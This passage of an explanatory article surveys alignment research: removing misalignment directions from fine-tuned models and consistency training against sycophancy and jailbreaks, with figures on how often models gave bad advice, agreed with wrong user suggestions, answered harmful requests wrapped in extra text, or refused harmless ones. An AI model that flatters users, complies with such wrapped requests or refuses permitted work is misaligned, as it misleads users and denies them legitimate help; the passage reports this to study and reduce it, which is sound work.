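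The choice of direction also matters. Li and colleagues took a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice, which gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. Removing that model's own misalignment direction after training cut the rate to 1.3%, but removing a direction taken from a version of the same model fine-tuned on insecure code raised it to 15.3%. The study removed a single direction after training, so it doesn't contradict the BLOCK-EM result, but it is a good reason to check a direction taken from another model before relying on it.

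### Training for equal answers to equivalent prompts

Some unwanted behaviour depends on a cue that should make no difference. A model may answer "What is 2 + 2?" correctly, yet agree with a user who adds that they like the wrong option. Researchers call this sycophancy. Consistency training targets it with pairs of prompts that differ only in the cue. In the version that works on outputs, each pair goes through three steps:

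1. The original model answers the prompt without the cue.
2. The researchers attach that answer to the prompt with the cue.
3. Fine-tuning makes the model more likely to give that answer, by minimising −log P(answer | prompt with cue).

This resembles the invariance penalties for images, but the pairs specify exactly what should not matter, so the method doesn't have to infer it from differences between domains.

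Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, compared this version with one that penalises the squared distance between the model's internal activations for the two prompts, over the text they share at the end. They trained on three sets of questions and tested on a fourth, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects. The two versions reduced sycophancy about equally, and neither lowered accuracy on ordinary MMLU questions. After training to match activations, the smallest model, Gemma 2 2B, resisted the user's suggestion on 64% of questions, up from 49%.

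The questions in this test were new, but the cue was still a user suggesting a wrong answer. The result is good evidence of transfer to other questions and weak evidence of transfer to other kinds of pressure.

A second experiment went further by including unfamiliar cues. It used harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused when they were plain but answered when extra text surrounded them, and the test set mixed kinds of surrounding text seen in training with new ones. On one of the two test collections, training on outputs cut the share of harmful requests that the model answered from 67.8% to 2.9%. The model also refused more harmless requests that merely looked dangerous. Averaged over the test collections, the two versions made different trade-offs:

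| Version | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Matching activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Matching outputs | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of harmless requests with proper answers would correct the extra refusals, but they did not test this.

Consistency training copies whatever the original model does without the cue, including its mistakes. Irpan and colleagues therefore kept only the harmful requests that the model had refused in their plain form. Without such filtering, the training can reinforce bad behaviour, the risk named in the title of *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) also cites evidence that the method can worsen misalignment a model already has. For example, if a model gives bad medical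 advice whether or not the cue is present, consistency training would not correct it.
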